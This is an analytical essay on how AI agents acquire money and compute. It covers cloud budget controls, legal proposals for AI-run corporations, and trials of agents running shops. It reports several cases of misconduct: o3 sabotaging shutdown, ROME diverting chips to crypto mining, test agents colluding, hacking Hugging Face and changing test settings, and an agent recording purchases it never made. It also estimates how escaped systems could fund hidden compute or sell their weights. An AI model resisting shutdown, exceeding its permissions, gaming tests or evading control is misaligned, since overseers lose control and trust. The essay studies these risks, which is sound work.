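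Goals that are easy to satisfy weaken the incentive, but in this example they never remove it. With $100,000, the agent is almost certain to succeed, yet it should still accept a risk of up to about 1 in 22,000 to get more. If it is confident that nobody is watching, it should take the extra money. In theory, a goal with a definite stopping point avoids this. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention economist Herbert Simon's 1956 proposal for agents that accept any plan above a set standard instead of looking for the best one. They doubt that this would be safe, because an agent could also meet the standard by building a second, more powerful agent without that limit. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives another exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. That goal would discourage it from acquiring more, but a system with no other goal would be useful to few owners.

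An owner may also misjudge how easily a goal can be satisfied. The agent's incentive to get more money depends on how hard it believes the task is, and it may be wrong. When Mythos concluded that nobody could improve on the known attacks on AES, by its own estimate extra money had no value. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, believing a $1,000 task will cost $10,000, may take risks for money it doesn't need.

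### Using an agent's assets to control it

If an agent needs resources, anyone who can take them away has some power over it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, build a legal proposal on this idea, which they call the resource constraint thesis. To achieve its goals, an agent needs money, energy and above all compute, without which it can't run. People who worry about AI usually treat the pursuit of resources as a danger. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out that this pursuit also gives the law a way to influence an agent that doesn't fear punishment or respect rules.

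One proposal is a new legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AI agents would run it, and humans listed on a public register would own it. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A managing agent would hold a digital key to the assets and could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. If the A-corp harmed someone, a court could take some of its assets without having to work out which of a thousand short-lived copies did the damage. The agents would then have less to spend on their goals.

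In the worked example, a court that takes half of a $10,000 budget cuts the agent's chance of success from 63 to 39 percent. Taking half of $100,000 cuts it only from 99.995 to 99.3 percent, which would hardly deter the agent, although the threat of losing everything would still be a strong deterrent. Partial penalties therefore work best on agents for which extra resources matter a lot, and those agents also have the most to gain from theft. Penalties also depend on the agents being able to use the assets themselves. If the human owner withdraws all the profits, the agents lose little when a court takes what is left. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might let successful agents spend a share of the profits on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

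A court can seize only the assets it can reach, so Arbel and colleagues discuss an agent that secretly copies its model's parameters to another server. They compare the copy to DNA in a test tube, because it can't do anything until somebody supplies compute. They expect most sellers of compute to prefer dealing with an A-corp whose contracts a court will enforce. They accept that this preference wouldn't be enough to stop such copies from getting compute, because agents can present false credentials and some sellers would rather not know who their customers are. They therefore want the law to require agents to register and businesses to check that they have, with penalties that could include joint liability for businesses that don't check.

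Such laws could make unlawful compute more expensive. If it cost five times the normal price, $10,000 would buy what $2,000 buys on the open market, and the weather agent's chance of success would fall from 63 to 18 percent. But checks on customers can't stop an agent that breaks into a machine instead of renting one, and agents have already taken compute without permission. The agent wouldn't need a large machine, since a capable open-weight model can run on a single high-end chip.

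An agent might also obey the law until it was strong enough to ignore it. Arbel and colleagues reply that a lawful way to build up assets makes rebellion less attractive, and that the state can monitor and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They also expect other A-corps to defend a legal order they profit from. These restraints depend on enforcement remaining a real threat. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the model of regions and resources, agents in that model trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking resources by force.

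Short-lived agents are also hard to deter because lawsuits can take years. The weather agent runs for about three weeks, and if its goal concerns only those weeks, a later judgment gives it no reason to act differently. Arbel and colleagues answer that the A-corp outlives its agents. Because the A-corp will pay for the mistakes of short-lived helpers, the managing agent has a reason to keep their permissions narrow. The law then influences the manager directly, and the helpers mostly through the limits the manager sets.

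A helper might still care about later losses if its goal extends to the A-corp or to other copies of itself. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tried to shut models down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown of "the machine" instead of itself. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt said the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. This is weak evidence, because small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour for many other reasons.

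The thesis is weakest for agents without stable goals, because a system whose goals will soon change has little reason to protect its future budget. Arbel and colleagues define an agent as something that behaves in ways that promote particular goals, so anything that fits the definition has something to lose. But a language model's goals may change with its instructions. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen, and they can't say whether the two would cooperate or fight over the money.

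One argument is that A-corps whose agents pursue conflicting goals will waste their money and fail, so the survivors will behave as if they had coherent goals. This would take time, and the failing A-corps could do a lot of harm before their money ran out. This competition also favours any A-corp that stays solvent, including one that lives off undetected crimes.

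## Spending limits in cloud accounts and computing used without permission

So far, the weather agent's $10,000 has worked like cash, which runs out. But most cloud accounts bill customers after they use the machines. The provider adds up the usage and charges a card. An agent on such an account stops at $10,000 only if somebody has set up controls that stop it.

### How a provider enforces a budget

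Some controls apply before the agent does anything. To open an account, a customer usually gives a name, contact details and a working payment card, mainly so that the provider knows somebody will pay. The customer's programs then identify themselves to the provider with secret codes called keys. Each key has its own permissions, so one might let a program only read stored files, while another lets it start new machines. The provider's system rejects any request that the permissions don't cover.

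The cloud provider also refuses any request that would take the account over its quota. Logan Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, points out that permissions and quotas can both stop an action immediately, because they depend on the request and not on the bill. Neither therefore depends on what an agent has already spent. An agent with a quota of eight B300 chips could keep spending $87 an hour within that quota for as long as the payment card works.

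A dollar limit depends on billing data, which arrives late. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, updates the figures behind its budget tool up to three times a day, typically eight to twelve hours apart. The tool sends an alert when spending passes a threshold, and AWS warns customers that they may already have overspent by then. A customer can also set up an automatic response, such as a policy that stops the account from creating more machines, but it depends on the same delayed figures.

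For an agent that rents chips, the worst case is easy to work out:

largest overspend = chips allowed by the quota × price per chip-hour × hours of delay

If a spending alert arrives twelve hours late, an agent with a quota of eight B300s at $10.85 an hour each can overspend by about $1,040, or a tenth of its budget. With a quota of 800, it can overspend by about $104,000. A slow alert is therefore close to useless unless the quota is tight.

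A hard spending cap cuts off a service without waiting for a person to respond to an alert. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026), Google did not let developers set monthly dollar limits on their use of its Gemini models until March 2026. Seven months earlier, a billing fault had left some developers with charges above $70,000 for services they had never used. In July 2026, Google Cloud began a public trial of similar caps on a few other services.

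Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a system that estimates costs from list prices, which is faster than waiting for the actual bill, and blocks new requests once the estimate passes the cap. Requests already under way run to completion, and the customer pays for any further use before the block takes effect. Each cap covers one service within one project. Only four services are eligible, and ordinary rented machines are not among them, so a spend cap would not limit the weather agent's largest expense.

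The caps also reset on the first day of each month. If the weather agent had a $10,000 cap and worked from 20 November to 10 December, it could spend $20,000. Anyone with the right permission can lift a cap early, and the cap then normally stays off until the next month. An owner who wants the cap to hold has to keep that permission from the agent.

Amazon announced a faster control in December 2026. Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent* describes a gateway that gives each user, group or application a dollar budget and enforces it before a request reaches the AI model. This should remove most of the delay for model calls. It doesn't help when an agent spends money on renting machines, because those rentals aren't model calls.

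### The $6,531 bill

In May 2026 an agent ran up a bill of $6,531 in about a day on a job that needed only a very cheap server. The fullest account is *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), written by a member of DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the technology that connects the internet's networks. On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522 posted a request on DN42's website. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent whose user, JertLinc, wanted it to join DN42 and build an index of the network. It asked an administrator to handle the registration because its instructions didn't allow it to write code there, and it gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers told it to read the guide.

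According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent then chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each to survey the network, and equipment to share the traffic among them, so that it could scan at 20 gigabits a second and keep running if something failed. Most of DN42 runs on small rented servers, and its members estimated that one such server, at $5 a month, could have done the whole job.

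The operator's account is short and survives mainly in quotations by Lan Tian and Kelly. After about a day the operator wrote, "i have stopped the agent, the cost too high and much charges on card". In an email to the DN42 mailing list an hour later, the operator gave the size of the bill and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The operator later explained that the agent had deployed the same template over and over. A template lists the machines and services to create, so each deployment added more running machines. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

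The original bill would have paid for the small server for 109 years at $5 a month. Nothing in the story suggests that the agent was trying to accumulate computing power. It badly overestimated what the job required and then repeated an expensive step without checking the cost. The budget version assumes a fixed sum, but the agent never had one, because it could in effect spend whatever the card allowed.

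Kelly cautions that outsiders can't check the original posts and emails, and that nobody knows whether the operator had set up any alerts. The case therefore shows an account with no effective control, rather than a control that failed. Lan Tian also describes members of the network misleading the agent and wasting its data traffic for fun, which may have added to the cost.

Cheap precautions would probably have prevented most of the damage. According to InfoQ, AWS can log the launch of a machine within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear. An alert on launches would have reached the operator while the bill was still small, and a rule against large machines would have blocked the agent's first request. The operator promised to restart with a more restricted key and a strict limit on scanning speed, but Kelly found no sign that this happened.

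### When a purchase brings new powers

Even a perfectly enforced budget limits only spending, and a new machine, account or key may let an agent do things it couldn't do before. A rented machine, for instance, often has its own identity and permissions, which let programs running on it use other parts of the account. If those permissions are broader than the agent's, the agent may gain them by starting the machine.

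*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated machine that can only read data. The agent orders a machine, and the purchase passes every check, since the payment is correct, the price is within budget and the provider confirms delivery. But the machine comes with an administrator's key and can act on outside networks, which gives the agent far more power than its owner intended.

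Their two other examples involve no net spending. In one, an agent allowed only one helper signs up for four free ones under different names. In the other, the agent buys something and gets a refund, but the access key that came with the purchase still works.

Zhu and Wang prove that checking the transaction more carefully can't solve the problem. Suppose two purchases produce identical records, but one delivers a harmless machine and the other a dangerous one. A monitor that has access only to the records must treat both purchases the same way, so it will either block the harmless machine or allow the dangerous one.

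The proposed remedy is to withhold whatever the agent acquires until a separate program has checked it. The program queries the provider to find out what the new resource can do, then compares the result with the task's limits and with everything the agent already has. The second comparison matters because two permissions can be safe separately but dangerous together. For example, an owner might let an agent read confidential files or publish to the web, but not both. Even when the agent is allowed to use the resource after these checks, it never receives the underlying key.

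In tests, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences of actions and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller test with real software containers, which are isolated environments for running programs, it allowed both safe cases and blocked all 16 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would handle an agent that found a route they hadn't thought of. The proofs also hold only if every acquisition passes through the checking program, and an agent that already holds a powerful key could bypass it.

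Large cloud companies already do part of this. Zhu and Wang note that AWS requires separate permissions to start a machine and to attach a particular identity to it, and that Google has a similar rule. A sensible owner would let the weather agent start only one approved type of machine, with an identity that can reach only the forecasting data.

### What the law requires providers to check

All of these controls protect the customer from its own agent or the provider from an unpaid bill, but they do little to establish who is behind an account that pays on time. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers do the same, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help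 with cyberattacks. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The checks that did become law come from export controls aimed mainly at China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how, for several years, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy the best American chips could rent time on them in other countries. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register allowed some chip exports to China if the recipient screened its remote users. A much broader rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

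Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says suppliers must ask whether the data centre's customers include such companies, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A data centre that already provides them with computing above the rule's threshold has 90 days to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that suppliers and operators may also have to find out about their customers' customers, because the rule covers services sold through intermediaries.

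The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $50,000 a day to rent at October prices. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. WilmerHale adds that it's unclear whether the Commerce Department has the authority for every part of the rule, because the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it such powers, has not passed.

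Even a threshold that is low for a national AI industry is far above what one agent needs. The weather agent rents eight chips, and a private copy of a leading open-weight model also fits on eight. The rule is also based on where a customer has its headquarters, and it does not require providers to find out whether a person or an AI system is running the account. Some sellers have rented out several eight-chip machines at a time without asking for identification. In late 2026, the legal checks would make it hard for a restricted company to rent a large cluster openly, but they would rarely catch a small unauthorised AI system.

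### Stolen access and agents that broke the rules

Criminals already steal access to AI models on a commercial scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets in stolen credentials. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on a cheap model and expected to pay less than $100, but its keys also worked for much more expensive models.

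Thieves target access to AI models because they can resell it immediately, whereas they would first have to find a profitable use for ordinary computing. The victims' bills are good evidence that people can take a lot of AI work without paying, but weaker evidence about what an AI system could do alone, since humans run the markets for stolen access.

Agents have also misused computing without any criminal directing them. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained a coding agent called ROME by trial and error. According to their technical report, it diverted some of its training chips to mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Security alerts from the company's cloud systems exposed the activity. The incident fits Omohundro's argument about resource-seeking but doesn't confirm it. Trial-and-error training produces many odd actions, and an agent may do something that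 makes money without planning to use the money. The chips also belonged to the people training the model, who could stop it as soon as they noticed.

A far larger incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also built on the others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code.

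These agents were after information, not chips, and they ran throughout on computing that OpenAI was paying for. The episode still weakens the resource argument in one respect, because an agent that can run commands on its developer's research computers has got past the barrier that would normally keep it from using them for something else. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents could keep such machines once people were trying to remove the agents. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

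### How much computing could unauthorised systems hold?

Even a theft of $1 million would be small compared with the billions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. The thief can use a stolen key for a hosted model only to get answers from that model, not to train a new model or run a private copy. Those answers are also billed at retail prices, well above the cost of the computing. At the ratio of price to chip cost that vLLM calculated for Opus 5, the computing behind a $1 million bill would have cost about $70,000.

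At the November rent, $1 million in cash would pay to run a private copy of Kimi K3 on eight B300s for almost 16 months. That could be very useful to an agent whose goal was to stay in operation somewhere or to work on one long problem.

Stolen accounts rarely last 16 months, because the victim sees a bill and the provider cancels the key. For a rough estimate, suppose that each stolen account yields $14,000 a day and that the thief can exchange this for chips at the market rent. Keeping 1,000 B300s running costs $260,000 a day, so the thief needs about 19 such accounts at any time and has to replace each one when its owner notices. At about three agents to a chip, the density that vLLM achieved, 1,000 chips would run 3,000 K3 agents. Keeping this large workforce running would require a steady series of crimes, each of which would give investigators another chance to find it.

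The known cases of computing used without permission are only those that somebody caught. Thefts that produce a large bill are easy to notice, but an agent using a few idle chips in a big data centre might go unnoticed for much longer. The known cases support the claim that large thefts tend to end quickly, but they can't be used to estimate how many small ones continue.

People who study this risk disagree about whether governments and companies could keep unauthorised systems from getting chips. Optimists argue that buying computing is easier to police than the crimes that fund it, because there are only so many large sellers. They add that an operation becomes easier to detect as it grows. A small one could survive, but it would fall further behind developers with far more chips.

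The opposing view is that total removal would be very hard. Many powerful chips are already in private hands around the world, including those in gaming computers, and no register lists them. Some countries would probably keep looser rules than others. If an AI system ran as dozens of separate groups, investigators who found one would not necessarily find the rest, and states have often struggled to eliminate insurgents and criminal hackers organised in this way. Chinese companies rented restricted chips abroad for years, which lends this view some support, though the parallel is imperfect because those companies were using a gap in the rules more than hiding.

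The two sides disagree less about what share of the world's chips such systems could hold. Even some who think the systems would be hard to eliminate don't expect them to hold 5 percent or to match a well-funded company. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, to take an illustrative figure, 5 percent would be a million chips. Renting them would cost $66 million a day at October prices, and they would draw about as much electricity as a large power station produces, both of which seem very hard to hide.

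Scattered chips are also less useful than the same number in one building. Suppose a model has 10 trillion parameters, uses a quarter of them for each token, and runs across 20 machines with eight H100s each. If the connections between the machines carry one gigabyte a second and each token requires 32 kilobytes of traffic, the system can process at most about 30,000 tokens a second. At half that speed, which is more realistic, the chips would do useful work less than a quarter of the time. Training a model this way would be harder still, because the chips have to exchange much more data.

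People still disagree about what an unauthorised AI system could do with a small share of computing power, and the answer depends on how fast other developers progress. If leading developers keep advancing, a system with a few thousand chips has little chance of catching up. If governments imposed a long pause on AI development, the system could ignore it, and its chips would matter more each year as software improved. Optimists reply that governments able to enforce a pause could also restrict chip sales to unknown buyers. That seems right for large purchases, but finding every hidden machine would be harder than enforcing a pause, because a pause needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies with enormous data centres, and hidden machines could be anywhere.

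## Whether an AI system could earn the money it needs

Stolen computing usually lasts only until the victim sees the bill. Nobody has the same reason to cut off an agent that sells useful work. To cover its own costs, such an agent must earn more than a dollar for each dollar it spends on compute. If it could do that, the argument that a limited budget would hold it back would not apply.

Suppose the agent reinvests everything, and each week it gets back *r* dollars for every dollar it spends. After *n* weeks, a starting sum *M* has become

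*M* × *r*^*n*

An agent whose money grows 10% a week would turn $1,000 into $1 million in about 73 weeks. An agent that loses 10% a week would lose half its money in under seven weeks. Two agents of nearly equal skill could therefore end up with very different amounts of money.

This example assumes that the agent can always find more customers. Suppose it can find profitable uses for only $20,000 of compute a week. It reaches that level after about 32 weeks and then earns a steady $2,000 a week, so reaching the million takes about ten years. Some customers refuse to pay or demand refunds. If one payment in ten fails, the $1.10 becomes 99 cents and the account shrinks. A bank or payment company may also freeze the account. With a 2 percent chance each week of losing everything to a freeze, the agent has only a 23 percent chance of lasting 73 weeks.

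Fixed costs matter most at the start. A private copy of Kimi K3 costs about $14,600 a week at November rental prices, so an agent can't start with $1,000 if it has to run its own copy of a leading model.

### What freelance work would pay

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can do work that people have paid for. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, including architectural plans, product designs, videos and data analyses. Each comes with a brief, input files and the version a professional produced. The professionals valued the work at $143,991 in total, averaging $633 per project with a median of $200. The median project took 11.5 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The share of projects that pass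 is the automation rate.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The following summer, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, which the company released in November 2026, and 21.3 percent for the model's nearest rival in its comparison.

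The spending limits in the tests allow a rough estimate of profit, which the index doesn't measure. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives a limit of $30 of AI use per project for the first tests. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The table assumes that Fable 5.2 also had a $150 limit, that each agent spends its whole limit on every project, and that clients pay only for work that passes.

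| Agent | Automation rate | Spending limit | Return per dollar at the average price ($633) | Return per dollar at the median price ($200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | $30 | $0.53 | $0.17 |
| Opus 4.8 (summer 2026) | 8.3% | $50 | $1.05 | $0.33 |
| Fable 5 (summer 2026) | 15.8% | $150 | $0.67 | $0.21 |
| Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $1.74 | $0.55 |

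At the average price, Fable 5.2 easily meets the self-funding condition. Opus 4.8 barely meets it, but does better than Fable 5 because it costs much less to run. At the median price, every agent loses money. A few expensive projects raise the average, so an agent's income would depend heavily on whether it could win and complete them.

The early successes were mostly on cheap projects. Manus passed 2.5 percent of projects, but these were worth only $1,720, or 1.2 percent of the total value of all projects. If Fable 5.2's successes were as skewed toward cheap projects, its $1.74 would fall to about 83 cents. The skew has probably shrunk, since the Center for AI Safety found that newer models do no worse on projects that took professionals longer. The table also overstates costs, because many projects finish below the spending limit. An agent that learned which jobs suit it could also decline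 the rest.

The index leaves out the work of finding clients and bidding against other freelancers, as well as the commission a platform would charge. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded physical work, teamwork and projects that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

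Failures would not only waste compute but also damage a real freelancer's reputation. Fable 5.2 would disappoint more than half of its clients, and few people rehire a freelancer with that record. It could avoid this by holding back its bad work, but only if it could tell which work was bad. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges had passed 6.3 percent.

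### Trials with shops

Running a shop tests some of what the index leaves out, because the agent has to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers for months. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and staff talked the model into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports in a December follow-up that newer models did better in the second phase and that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it made an offer. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of this second agent.

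The office shop had unusually favourable conditions. Its customers worked in the building, and people delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and approved every purchase. An independent agent would have to pay for that labour, for floor space and for its own tokens.

Andon Labs, the company that set up the shop with Anthropic, also runs a simulated vending business. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes the first version. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, declared the business closed and then complained by email that it was still being charged fees. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy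 would end the year with about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 won a contest between three models in the summer of 2026 with an average of $11,182.

The tokens for such a run cost a large part of what the business makes. A run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the rules. Those tokens would cost $2,400 to $4,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, or $6,000 to $10,000 at the price of $100 per million given in the agents' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished its year with $7,204.

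A simulation also can't include the real work of filling a vending machine, but it can charge for it. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, has agents manage a network of machines and pay for a visit every time they restock. Four of the five models tested did worse than a simple program that follows fixed stock-control rules.

Results are worse when an agent has to cover real rent and wages. In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude models, a shop in San Francisco, a company credit card and $100,000, and told it to make a profit. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). If Luna kept 10 cents of every dollar of sales, it would need $75,000 in sales a month just to cover the rent. By September Luna had $60,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of its tokens, according to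 a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Luna also made mistakes that had little to do with rent. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store* reports that Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also forgot to schedule its staff, so the shop closed for three days. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. An employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted Luna to look the policy up.

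The trial closest to the $1,000 example ended in December 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. A business that offered same-day printing of funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

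Three days is too short to judge an unknown business that has to advertise, and the rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. But Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts, card payments and web hosting, so the agents had help that an independent system would lack.

Scores in the simulation have risen with each new model and have not levelled off, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the company. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that humans probably couldn't run the office machine much better, and that a company like Walmart was perhaps two years away from running without people. Petersson sells a platform for AI-run companies, so his forecast deserves some caution. In a trial with about 25 journalists, one of the company's agents lost track of several orders and recorded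 purchases it hadn't made. This weakness matters for self-funding because turning $1,000 into $1 million means handling far more business at once.

### Competition from other copies

An AI system that got better at running a shop would still face a more basic obstacle, which is competition. If anyone can rent the same model, other people will use it to sell the same work. At $150 an attempt and a 41.3 percent success rate, an acceptable project from the Remote Labor Index costs about $363 to produce, while professionals charged an average of $633. The first agent to offer such work could keep most of the difference. Once others offer it too, each can win customers by charging a little less, until the price is close to $363 and the agents earn back only about what they spend.

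Mazeika and colleagues included a measure of this, called autoflation, in the index. It is the percentage by which the total cost of the 240 projects falls when each is done by the cheapest acceptable method, human or AI. Cheaper tokens don't help an agent for long either. Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but every competitor using the model got the same discount.

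An independent copy would also have higher costs than most of its rivals, because it would have to buy tokens at retail prices or rent chips at about five times what they cost a large owner. If the price of the work settled near a large owner's costs, the copy would lose money on every job. Sellers can try to avoid this by agreeing not to undercut each other, but such agreements are fragile. In the summer vending contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

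The competition argument is convincing for routine work that many sellers can supply, but prices take time to fall. Many small business owners also make a living with tools anyone can rent, because they know a particular trade or have loyal customers. An agent might do the same, and it wouldn't need to get rich to keep running. Renting one B300, which is enough to run a capable smaller model, costs about $95,000 a year at the November price.

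The argument fails when a system is better than anything on sale. A copy of an unreleased model might do work that no competitor could match and charge high prices for it. Its lead would probably be short, since open-weight models have recently trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months. In six months, $1,000 growing at 10 percent a week becomes about $12,000. At 50 percent a week it would become $38 million, if there were enough demand for the system's work. A brief lead would therefore earn the system a lot only if its advantage were very large or it started with plenty of money.

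Customers might not notice such an advantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods for the company's staff. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that the project involved 69 employees, 186 deals and $4,000 of goods, and that participants could not detect a striking gap in performance between versions of the market. If a stronger model can get better prices from weaker ones without being noticed, it has a source of profit that competition would not quickly remove. But the average deal was worth about $22, and companies would check a large contract more carefully.

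Investors can also spare an agent from having to fund itself for a while. An agent that raises $1 million at the start skips the 73 weeks, and investors sometimes fund losses for years if they expect a large market later. Luna has survived its losses only because Andon Labs gave it $100,000. But investors who can rent the same model have little reason to back one particular copy, so this route also favours a system with something scarce to offer.

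### Selling the model itself

One scarce thing that an escaped system might have is its own parameters, also called weights. Xu, in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, drew on interviews with Carl Shulman to argue that these could make it far richer than its bank balance suggests. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities.)

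Xu compares the system to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's wealth doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. But if the employee knows the fund's trading strategies, that knowledge may be worth closer to a tenth of the fund, and other funds would pay for it.

In Xu's main example, a company spends $1 trillion to train a model, which escapes and offers its weights to a competitor. Xu assumes that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times the training cost and that a second seller halves the available profits. Xu also assumes that the competitor wins only 10 to 50 percent of the market because customers' habits, lawsuits over pirated property and distrust of a rogue AI hold it back. Xu concludes that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to the competitor. Multiplying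 the assumptions gives a range of $50 billion to $750 billion, because Xu's upper figure leaves out the halving of profits.

Even the corrected range, 5 to 75 percent of the training cost, would be $100 million to $1.5 billion for a model that cost $2 billion to train. $100 million would rent about 1,000 B300s for a year. Xu expects the value of weights to grow with the market. If investors see AGI coming, they will spend enormous sums on training until the likely return falls from thirtyfold to perhaps threefold, so the weights of an early AGI could be worth a noticeable share of the world's wealth.

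Turning the weights into money would be much harder than this suggests. A buyer who receives the files can refuse to pay, and the system can't sue. It could keep the files secret and sell its services instead, but then it would need chips before it had any income. The buyer would also be running a system that has already escaped from one owner. Each sale creates another competitor, which lowers the price of the next copy and of the system's own work. The weights of an open-weight model would be worth nothing to a buyer. Xu's argument is a good reason not to judge an escaped system's wealth by its cash alone, but the system would still need a buyer willing to deal with it.

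### Contracts, bank accounts and tax

Legitimate business also requires a person or company that the law recognises. An AI system can't hold a bank account or sign a contract in its own name, and a tax authority needs a taxpayer to hold responsible. Setting up a company doesn't solve this by itself. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human, and that American "know your customer" rules require financial firms to tie transactions to identifiable people. Earning money through crime would avoid some of these requirements, but give the authorities a reason to seize the money and shut the system down.

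A human partner can remove most of the legal barriers by owning a company and letting the agent run it. Luna's shop, for example, belongs to a subsidiary of Andon Labs, which formally employs the workers, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The founders signed the lease. In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering outsiders a platform called Pion, which gives agents email, a phone line, banking and a web browser so they can run a company for its owner. Pion has a waiting list, and Andon Labs monitors the agents automatically.

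The partner will usually want a share of the money. If the agent earns $1.10 for each dollar it spends and the partner takes a fifth of the profit, reaching $1 million takes 90 weeks instead of 73. If the partner takes a tenth of the revenue instead, the agent keeps only 99 cents for each dollar it spends, so it loses money and never reaches $1 million.

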